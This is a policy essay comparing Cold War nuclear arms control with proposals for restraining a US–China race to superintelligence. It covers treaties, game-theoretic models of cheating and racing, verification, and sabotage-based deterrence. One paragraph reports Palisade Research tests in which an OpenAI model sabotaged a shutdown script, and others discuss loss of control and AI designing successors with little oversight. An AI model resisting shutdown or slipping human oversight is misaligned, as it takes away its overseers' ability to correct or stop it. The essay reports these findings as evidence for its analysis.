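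Some of the differences favour an agreement on AI. The superpowers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers are less starkly opposed and better informed. That may be less true now, but American and Chinese researchers still read one another's papers, which Soviet and American bomb designers could not do.

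Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They mention a historian's speculation that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. They therefore advise readers to learn less from the outcome than from how people formed their beliefs and misread one another. Historians know much more about the American side. So the failure of 1946 is weak evidence that an ambitious AI treaty must fail, though it is good evidence about which clauses cause trouble.

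### The agreements that rivals did reach

The treaties that followed were much narrower. None put anything under international ownership, and each limited only things the two sides could count.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Its own detectors | Still in force |
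| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers: 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet on land, up to 710 and 950 at sea | Satellites and other national means | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles: 100 interceptors at each of two sites, cut to one site in 1974 | Satellites and other national means | The United States left in 2002 |
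| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which it banned | Inspections for 13 years, and a permanent watch on one factory in each country | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules | Twelve kinds of inspection, with exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
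| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Up to 18 inspections a year, with exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

**The test ban.** Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. Tests in the air give off debris that drifts across borders, which is how American aircraft detected the Soviet test of 1949. Underground tests produce tremors that can be mistaken for earthquakes. The Americans asked for about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered three at most. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and parents were worried about fallout in milk. In 1963 the two sides settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout, but both countries tested more after 1963 than before it, nearly always underground.

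The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) became practical once satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them, so neither had to admit inspectors. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, and neither country could expect to win by building more. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers because the United States had more bombers and better missiles.

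SALT I had a serious flaw because it limited launchers but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union were both learning to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The United States converted 496 submarine launch tubes to a missile with about ten warheads each, so the tubes carried about 5,000 warheads but still counted as 496 launchers under the treaty. Both sides more than doubled their deployed strategic warheads during the 1970s without breaking the launcher limits.

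A compute cap could go wrong in the same way, since it limits FLOP rather than what a model can do. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it would grow 243-fold (3^5) in five years, the length of the SALT I agreement. By the end, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. This is the best argument for the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, unpleasant as they are.

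**The ABM Treaty.** The treaty limited missile defences because, if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles or worry that its rival might strike first and survive the reply. It left nearly all of each country open to attack to discourage both a buildup and a first strike. Agreement was easier because interceptors worked poorly and an attacker could overwhelm them cheaply, so neither government was giving up much. Congress was already looking ahead to SALT II, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* drew lessons for those talks from the failure of 1946.

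**The INF Treaty.** A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because a single banned missile is a violation. But even under this ban, permitted and banned missiles could be hard to tell apart. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out, eventually with X-ray equipment. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that every earlier Soviet leader had refused, because he wanted to cut military spending and remove the missiles that the United States had begun deploying in Western Europe in 1983. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles.

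**START I and New START.** START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried, so inspectors mostly had to count missiles. Under New START, inspectors picked a missile at a base, the hosts removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads. Soft covers hid the warheads themselves, so inspectors learned the number without learning the design. Of the methods the rivals developed, this one best handled the trade-off that had prevented agreement in 1946, but they needed decades of dealing with each other to develop it.

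### How many warheads there were

| Year | Warheads worldwide, approximately | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Fewer than 20 | Just after the Baruch Plan failed |
| 1949 | More than 100 | First Soviet test |
| 1959 | More than 10,000 | No limits |
| 1963 | 33,000 | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1970 | 38,000 | The NPT comes into force |
| 1986 | 70,000 | The peak, 14 years after SALT I |
| 2026 | 12,000 | New START expires |

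The first three figures come from Zaidi and Dafoe and cover the two superpowers, which had nearly all the weapons. The later figures are the usual public estimates, and the Soviet share is uncertain.

The world's stockpile nearly doubled in the 16 years after the nuclear powers promised in Article VI of the NPT to negotiate an end to the arms race. The Soviet Union accounted for nearly all of the growth. The American total had peaked in 1967, before any treaty limited it, and was slowly falling.

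The treaties deserve less credit for the later decline than the table might suggest. No agreement has ever capped either country's total number of warheads. The big cuts followed the end of the Cold War, and some of the largest were not required by any treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar promises. Neither side inspected the other to check that these promises were kept. START I then made the reductions in long-range forces harder to reverse and easier to trust.

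### New START's end

New START was in trouble well before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after expiry if Washington did the same. This arrangement would have had no verification, and the treaty ended without a successor.

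The American government had also wanted China in any new agreement. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, but its arsenal is growing quickly, and it has declined to join talks about limits until both countries reduce their arsenals much closer to its level. The old treaties were between two countries of similar strength, and nobody has found a formula for three unequal ones.

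The NPT review conference failed that spring partly as a result. States without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers neglect Article VI, and in 2026 the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) adds that the conference failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. Addressing it would have been a modest first step, since most governments already say that humans should control nuclear launches.

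### Whether rivals must first be vulnerable to each other

A RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025), offers an explanation for this record, which Hatz summarises. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The NPT became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an interest in stopping more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues likewise think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in restraint. They also warn that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

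The dates only loosely fit the idea that agreement requires equal forces, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed two treaties and began negotiating a third while American forces were well ahead. In 1959, when the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles that could reach America, they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases there and lets each side's observers go anywhere on the continent. When they signed the test ban in 1963, the United States had about 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, negotiations on the NPT started in earnest in 1965, as the two countries tacitly worked together to prevent a coming wave of new nuclear states. The American lead in warheads was then about five to one.

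But a country can be vulnerable to a rival with a smaller arsenal. A few dozen missiles that survive a first strike are enough to destroy a country's largest cities, and Soviet forces reached that level some years before they matched American ones. Nobody can say exactly when, and in 1963 American planners might still have hoped to destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground. The NPT, signed in 1968, fits the argument of Boudreaux and colleagues much better than the test ban does.

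The early agreements also required little of the superpowers. Neither needed bases in Antarctica, both could go on testing underground, and the NPT mainly bound other countries. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that, as a general rule, arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. Trager explains the treaties against chemical and biological weapons in a similar way, since some powerful states thought they already had more effective weapons. SALT, INF and START are exceptions to Trager's rule because they limited the two strongest states, and all of them came after the superpowers became vulnerable to each other. The RAND argument therefore holds for limits on the rivals' own main forces, but not for agreements in general.

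Even in the narrower form, vulnerability was not enough. The superpowers could destroy each other by the late 1960s, yet the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986. The satellites needed to verify SALT I arrived in the same decade as vulnerability. With only one rivalry to study, nobody can separate the two causes. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union pursued arms control partly for strategic stability but also to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared that a less orderly world would make war between them more likely.

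An older case also counts against Boudreaux and colleagues. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the naval powers' largest warships although none of them could annihilate the others, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan later renounced the treaty, and it lapsed at the end of 1936. So an unequal bargain is possible, but the weaker party may not accept it for long.

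### When one side leads in AI

If the RAND argument is right, a country far ahead in AI would behave roughly as the United States did in 1946. It would offer terms that preserved its lead, and its rival would refuse them and speed up its own program. But the gap in AI is much smaller than the nuclear gap was. Scher and colleagues estimate it at about six months, while the Soviet Union needed four years to match the first bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that parity in 1946 would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find, and the United States and China are closer to parity now than the superpowers were before about 1970.

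The freeze in the MIRI draft looks better in this light than the Baruch Plan did. Both founders would accept the same cap at the same time, both would admit inspectors, and neither would have to reveal its resources first. China would probably object that the cap would let American companies keep their best existing models and a larger stock of chips, under monitoring, so they would restart with a lead if the treaty collapsed. A plan that took account of 1946 would probably let the weaker side catch up a little, as SALT I did by allowing the Soviets more launchers. This would be hard to sell in Washington, because American senators disliked those numbers and insisted on equal limits in future.

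A more basic difference is that nuclear weapons reach a point where more of them add little. Once a country can be sure of striking back, its rival's extra warheads matter much less, so the weaker side can feel safe and the stronger side can accept cuts. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the advantage from AI comes in degrees. A government that is six months behind in AI may never reach a level at which it feels safe. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also disputes that threats of sabotage could make AI rivals vulnerable to each other as nuclear rivals are, arguing that such threats are not credible.

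Nuclear weapons themselves might reduce the pressure to race. James Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that artificial general intelligence will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an attack, which makes losing less frightening and a slower pace easier to accept. But if AI could find submarines or disable missiles, a country falling behind would have strong reason to race, or to strike while it could. Neither government can be sure whether AI will gain these abilities, so the one that is behind has to plan for the possibility that it will.

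Others in the same volume doubt that traditional arms control suits the problem, and Perry World House reports a proposal for an "AI cartel" of leading states. Trager suggests a similar arrangement for autonomous weapons, in which a few states could keep the technology and would then have reason to stop everyone else from acquiring it. Such an agreement resembles the American and Soviet partnership on the NPT and may be the easiest to reach. However, it would restrain third countries while the leaders kept racing each other, as they did for years under that partnership.

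People who most fear superintelligence have an answer to the RAND argument. If nobody can control such a system, it endangers its builder too, so the leader has a reason to stop however strong its rival is. The closest nuclear precedent is fallout. Radioactive debris from a country's own tests fell on its own citizens, and the treaty that dealt with it came when one side was far ahead. But the superpowers could still test underground, and parents could read about strontium in their children's baby teeth. A state that hoped to build superintelligence first would have no equally good substitute if it stopped, and the evidence of danger is more disputed. Much would depend on whether both governments came to believe in the danger at about the same time.

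## Models of racing, cheating and deterrence

Nobody can measure how bad it would be to lose control of a superintelligence, or how much a government would gain by building one first. Simple models are still useful because using them requires us to state our assumptions about the danger, the gain and the chance of catching a cheat, and they show which assumptions change the conclusion. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

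### When cheating pays

Suppose a state has promised not to train a forbidden model and considers doing so in secret. If it gets away with this, it gains G. If others catch it in time, it gets nothing from the project and suffers a penalty, L. Call the chance of detection p. On average, cheating is then worth:

(1 − p)·G − p·L

An agreement deters a government that weighs expected gains against losses only if the chance of detection is above G/(G + L), where G is the gain from undetected cheating and L is the penalty if caught. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, that threshold is 10/50, or 20 per cent, so inspections could deter cheating even if they missed most violations.

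The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises quickly with the gain from cheating. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, G might be 1,000, and with the same penalty the chance of detection would have to exceed 96 per cent. Bringing that threshold back to 20 per cent would take a penalty of 4,000. Both supporters of a ban and people who think a ban is hopeless tend to describe superintelligence as decisive. If they are right, ordinary sanctions would deter nobody, which may help explain why Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows sabotage and air strikes.

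Slow projects are easier to deter because inspectors have more time to find them. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project in any one year, a three-year project has a 27 per cent chance of being discovered, which could deter a cheater who would accept the risk of a one-year project. A limit on unmonitored chips can therefore deter cheating by making secret projects take longer, even if inspectors get no better at finding them.

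The penalty is the difference between how others treat a cheat and how they treat a state that complies. Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits when Washington reimposed sanctions, which left Tehran with less to lose by breaking them. Detection also deters little without a response. If spies catch half of all cheats but governments act on only 30 per cent of those cases, the effective chance of punishment is 15 per cent, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. A cheat might even keep what it gained, for example by copying a trained model before inspectors arrive. The expected penalty then has to outweigh the whole gain, so the chance of punishment needed to deter cheating becomes G/L, or 25 per cent here. If L is smaller than G, even certain detection doesn't deter.

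### When winning is worse than staying out

A state that expects to win the race also has to consider the chance, q, that it will lose control of its AI. Suppose it gains G if it wins and keeps control, and suffers a harm D if it wins and loses control. The expected value of winning is then (1 − q)·G − q·D, which is negative when q exceeds G/(G + D). With a gain of 10 and a harm of 100, that threshold is 10/110, or about 9 per cent.

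| Chance of losing control | Average value of the race to its winner |
|---|---|
| 1% | +8.9 |
| 5% | +4.5 |
| 9.1% | 0 |
| 20% | −12 |
| 50% | −45 |

The prize and the harm are the same in every row. An official who puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent should try hard to win, while one who puts it at 20 per cent should refuse to race even if victory were guaranteed. Better intelligence about the rival would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how dangerous the AI is. Scher and colleagues cite expert estimates of around 10 per cent for human extinction. That is close to the threshold above which even a guaranteed victory is not worth the risk, but the threshold depends entirely on the made-up values of G and D.

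Much of the harm from losing control would also fall on countries that had no say. If the harm were 100 to the racing state but 1,000 to the world, that state would accept a risk of up to 9 per cent, whereas the world as a whole should accept about 1 per cent. So governments that correctly weigh their own gains and losses could still run too much risk.

A nuclear bomb also endangers its owner, but mostly through what people do with it. A rival may strike back, an early-warning system may give a false alarm, or an officer may launch without orders. The bomb has no aims of its own, so q in the second inequality is close to zero, and a government that expects no retaliation has good reason to want to get one first.

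Superintelligence may be different because it would probably act as an agent, choosing its own steps towards a goal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that it "would not be a mere tool" and might not stay under its developer's control. They worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human oversight. Current evidence is suggestive at best. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let a script shut them down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. These contrived tests of a much weaker system show that a model can resist shutdown without being asked to, but they don't provide an estimate of q.

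Some of the atomic bomb's makers feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of this at three in a million. Under the inequality, that threshold implies a harm about 333,000 times the gain from the test. The paper suggests that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, which implies a harm of no more than nine times the gain. Compton's colleagues could also calculate their risk from known physics, and found it was below his threshold, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

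### If the rival may race anyway

Those calculations assume that a state loses nothing by staying out of the race. If a rival is certain to race and just as likely to lose control, staying out avoids none of the danger, and a state may as well try to win. This is the reasoning behind "someone will build it anyway", and it is sound under those assumptions. An agreement is valuable because it could change what happens when a state stays out.

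People often describe the race to superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the incentives may favour restraint more than that. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50 per cent chance of extinction and, if all goes well, leads the resulting world order. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent and the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the world order is somewhere between those two.

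Rushing is the better choice if the rival rushes, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at zero. Rushing alone is then worth 50 on average, and mutual restraint is worth 90 per cent of the value the country puts on a shared world. If the rival holds back, the country should do the same as long as it values a shared world above about 56. Mutual rushing and mutual restraint are then both stable, which makes the game a stag hunt, where cooperation lasts as long as each side expects it from the other. Carlsmith concludes that treating the rival's defection as certain can help bring it about.

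The result depends on both governments believing roughly these numbers. A government that puts its own chance of causing extinction at 5 per cent, and the chance under mutual restraint at 1 per cent, should rush unless a shared world is worth at least 96. Carlsmith accepts that a player who doubts the danger may rush whatever the other does, and may not want a mutual slowdown at all, in which case the game is not a stag hunt for that player. Prestige can also distort these calculations. Hatz describes research by Barnhart on how much prestige drove the American and Soviet space race.

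Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, then a rival has reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader must therefore hurry, which makes losing control more likely. A racer could reply that a short, secret race might end before anyone reacts, but that would leave very little time for safety work.

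### Leaders, laggards and cut corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states to deploy a powerful technology that gives the winner a lasting strategic advantage. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up. In each period, each state chooses whether to wait or deploy, and if it deploys, which version. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Stafford and colleagues vary the gap in knowledge, the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance, and "enmity", which is roughly how much each state dreads the other's victory.

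Enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, and when it matters it always raises it. The effect of a close race depends on the circumstances:

- If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't gamble. The danger then goes up if it catches the leader.
- If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, the laggard cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the leader may take more risks in response. Here the danger goes down if the laggard catches up.

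Stafford and colleagues compare the second situation to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cheating. This complicates the case for American export controls on chips. If Chinese developers are a few months behind and both governments dread losing, holding China just short of parity could be the most dangerous policy available. If the gap were very wide, the same controls might make the race less dangerous. Policymakers can't use the model to determine which case applies, because nobody has measured enmity on its scale.

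Safety research can also backfire in the model. When a technology becomes somewhat safer, a state that would have waited may deploy a more powerful version, which raises the total risk. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. That level is lower when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would deploy anyway.

People in a laboratory behave somewhat as Stafford and colleagues would expect. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose "unsafe" development more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's last move. Their general appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. A game between individuals differs greatly from a decision by a government with advisers, budgets and elections, but the finding suggests that careful people may take risks in a race that they would otherwise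 avoid.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models how rivals could avoid a race through a deal like the NPT. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing because each side loses by leaving it. But when the rewards of leadership are high, the rivals avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The NPT's bargain was mostly between countries with the bomb and countries far from having it, so it is weak evidence that two near-equals could make the same deal over superintelligence.

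### Technologies that resist inspection

Race models mostly leave out whether rivals could check each other's promises. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military and civilian versions apart, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access to catch a violation when the versions look alike, and that access exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies and the efforts to limit them, as follows.

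| | Few, specialised uses | Used throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with spying or restricted visits: warships, aircraft, tanks |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

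A centrifuge plant for reactor fuel looks like one for bombs, so nuclear technology belongs in the lower left box. Governments could tolerate inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspections to steal industrial secrets, but they raised no wider military objection and saw a benefit in showing Moscow that they had no bomb.

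The best evidence for the theory comes from technologies that moved between its categories. In 1964 talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow refused the inspections that Washington wanted. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not, and Washington stopped asking for inspections. Civilian spacecraft, in contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons, because one that could dock with a satellite could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. During the last round the two governments agreed to the INF Treaty's elaborate inspections, so hostility alone can't explain the failure.

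Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because any sign of a military purpose would lie inside the software, and governments would not let rivals examine software that runs both weapons and companies. The two scholars prefer rules about behaviour, such as a promise not to attack a certain target, to limits on what a country may possess. Others can respond to a breach of such a rule only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable for drones, but not for a technology whose first serious accident could leave no chance to recover.

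This is a forecast from a small sample, since AI was not one of the 24 cases and only five technologies fell in the dead zone. It also concerns AI in general, whereas the treaty drafts limit large training runs. These are much rarer than AI applications and need far more hardware, which may put them closer to the nuclear box. Secrecy would still be a problem, because a data centre that could train a forbidden model may also serve ordinary customers and hold valuable code.

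In 2025 the pair proposed moving AI out of the dead zone through an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. As Perry World House describes it, the cartel would make military systems recognisable through verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Firms would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. This might help with autonomous weapons, but it would do less about superintelligence, which a company could build for civilian reasons.

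### Deterrence by sabotage

If inspection is so difficult, rivals might rely on threats. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is the proposal of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They start from the position of a state that sees its rival close to superintelligence. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. In both cases the state has reason to disable the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of responses:

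1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training, or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable anyway, so the developer may not notice.
3. Open cyberattacks hit data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy those sites.
5. The state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

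Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre buried for protection would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still reach it. Since each side knows this, neither should try for a monopoly. They call this the default situation, but they want governments to maintain it by agreeing on the steps of the escalation ladder, building data centres far from cities, and leaving them unfortified, much as the ABM Treaty kept both superpowers open to attack.

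Deterrence through threats of sabotage leaves room for civilian AI. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections to identify data centres that only run consumer services and should be left alone. Without a way to tell which these are, an attack on a superintelligence project could shut down services that hospitals and businesses use. Deterrence therefore requires distinguishing ordinary from dangerous AI, as a treaty does.

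Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. This makes L close to zero in the first inequality. With a gain of 10 and a loss of only 2 in wasted spending, the chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 83 per cent before racing stopped making sense. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness, because a country that launches first expects to lose its cities as well as its missiles.

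Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to slow down or negotiate would justify firmer steps. This is a fair answer but a partial concession, because it defends sabotage more as a way to delay a race than as a way to prevent one. Making the threat strong enough to deter would mean raising L with attacks on other targets, which is the most dangerous part of the plan between nuclear powers.

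Another dispute is about when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether either country could get decisively ahead when they are only months apart. David Abecassis of MIRI worries instead that recursion might finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take months to years and consider a fully automated research programme a clear enough line. They also argue that vague lines can deter. American generals have never specified how severe a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the country's power grid.

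Detecting that a rival has crossed a red line is harder than setting one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as the scheme requires. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better training method. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race rather than to their proposal. They are partly right, since a state in an unregulated race may also attack on bad information. But a doctrine of striking in time to stop a rival makes any mistake about that rival's progress more dangerous. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a false report of a breakthrough could provoke an attack just as a true one could.

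In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks that a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence is the most dangerous phase, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners and raises the risk of accidents, misuse and war. Kreps's argument is stronger if the main danger is war by miscalculation, and Brundage's is stronger if the main danger is the technology itself.

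Hendrycks and Khoja compare their scheme to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is honest but uncomfortable, since force has not settled that dispute. A different RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), would make attacks less tempting by making the AI sector more resilient, so that a state that falls behind need not panic. Frelinger and Mueller also claim Cold War inspiration, presumably from nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard heavily protected data centres as a provocation. Governments would have to choose whether to protect data centres, as nuclear forces were protected, or leave them exposed, as cities were.

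### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject treaties altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They also argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would decide whether Chinese companies obeyed. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control as precedents.

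They also call the idea a "category error", arguing that arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in it. (They note that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them.) They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its adversaries chips, chip-making tools, cloud access, software and talent. They cite estimates that US control over these inputs will last five to ten years.

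Dodge and Hochberg think that p in the first inequality is high for the United States and low for China, so a treaty would restrain only one side. This is a serious problem wherever compliance depends on a government's good faith. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no effective verification, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme in violation of it. The argument is less convincing against agreements with inspectors, since the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched.

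Their alternative, denying China chips, has a similar weakness. Dodge and Hochberg describe how Chinese buyers evaded chip controls through false paperwork and cloud rental. Tightening those controls enough to hold China back would require learning a good deal about where the chips are, which is much of the information a compute treaty needs. Denial has the advantage of not needing Beijing's consent, but it can only slow China down, and it puts no limit on American companies.

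The larger gap concerns the second inequality, because Dodge and Hochberg do not estimate the chance that the United States would lose control of its own system. They cite the Palisade tests and write that models may need to count as agents in their own right, yet they recommend maximum speed. Their policy could be reasonable if the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, but at 20 per cent the United States might win the race and regret it, even if Dodge and Hochberg are right about everything China would do.

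### What restraint would cost

Carlsmith defends restraint but discusses its drawbacks at greater length than most advocates do. Even with perfect coordination, delay would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. Carlsmith estimates that an average person has about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying each year, and that a catastrophe unrelated to AI has about a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending humanity's future. On these figures, another year's pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from superintelligence by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a pause could easily achieve this for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only people alive today, would accept a pause of a few years at most.

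Under this way of counting, the speed of safety research matters more than the size of the danger. A 30 per cent risk that a pause would not reduce is no reason for a longer pause, while a 5 per cent risk that falls by one point a year may justify a pause of several years. Very high standards for lifting a ban, such as a formal proof of safety, are also harder to justify, because the other dangers continue while the ban lasts.

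Cheating becomes easier as methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 halvings), and one with 1 per cent in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow research and lengthen these times, but AI systems that do research could shorten them. Carlsmith thinks limits on compute could hold for at least a few years but doubts that they could last for decades. Scher and colleagues may need them to hold for much longer than a few years. Carlsmith also finds the surveillance required to enforce limits on research worldwide "extremely scary".

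Ending a pause safely may be as hard as starting one, because someone would have to review developers' safety cases without leaking their secrets. A national regulator can read a company's safety case without passing its secrets to competitors. An international body would probably employ Chinese and American staff, and each government would expect the other to learn its best methods through them. Sharing all methods would remove that problem, but the leader would lose its advantage. Nuclear inspectors have less trouble protecting secrets, because they can weigh uranium without learning how to design a better bomb.

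Carlsmith worries most that restraint could concentrate power. A single international project, or one country strong enough to police the rest, might prevent a dangerous race and then abuse its position. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. Racing carries both dangers too, and Carlsmith does not try to work out whether restraint makes them more or less likely overall. He concludes that governments should "build the brakes" now and keep the option of using them, while technical safety work continues. He is more hopeful about laws within a single country, where a regulator can license AI companies much as it licenses airlines and no rival country has to agree.

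## Whether useful AI can be separated from dangerous AI

A domestic licensing law, like a treaty, needs a line between permitted and forbidden AI. In nuclear arms control, that line works, to the extent it does, because nobody can build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that AI has no such ingredient, so nuclear rules are the wrong model for it.

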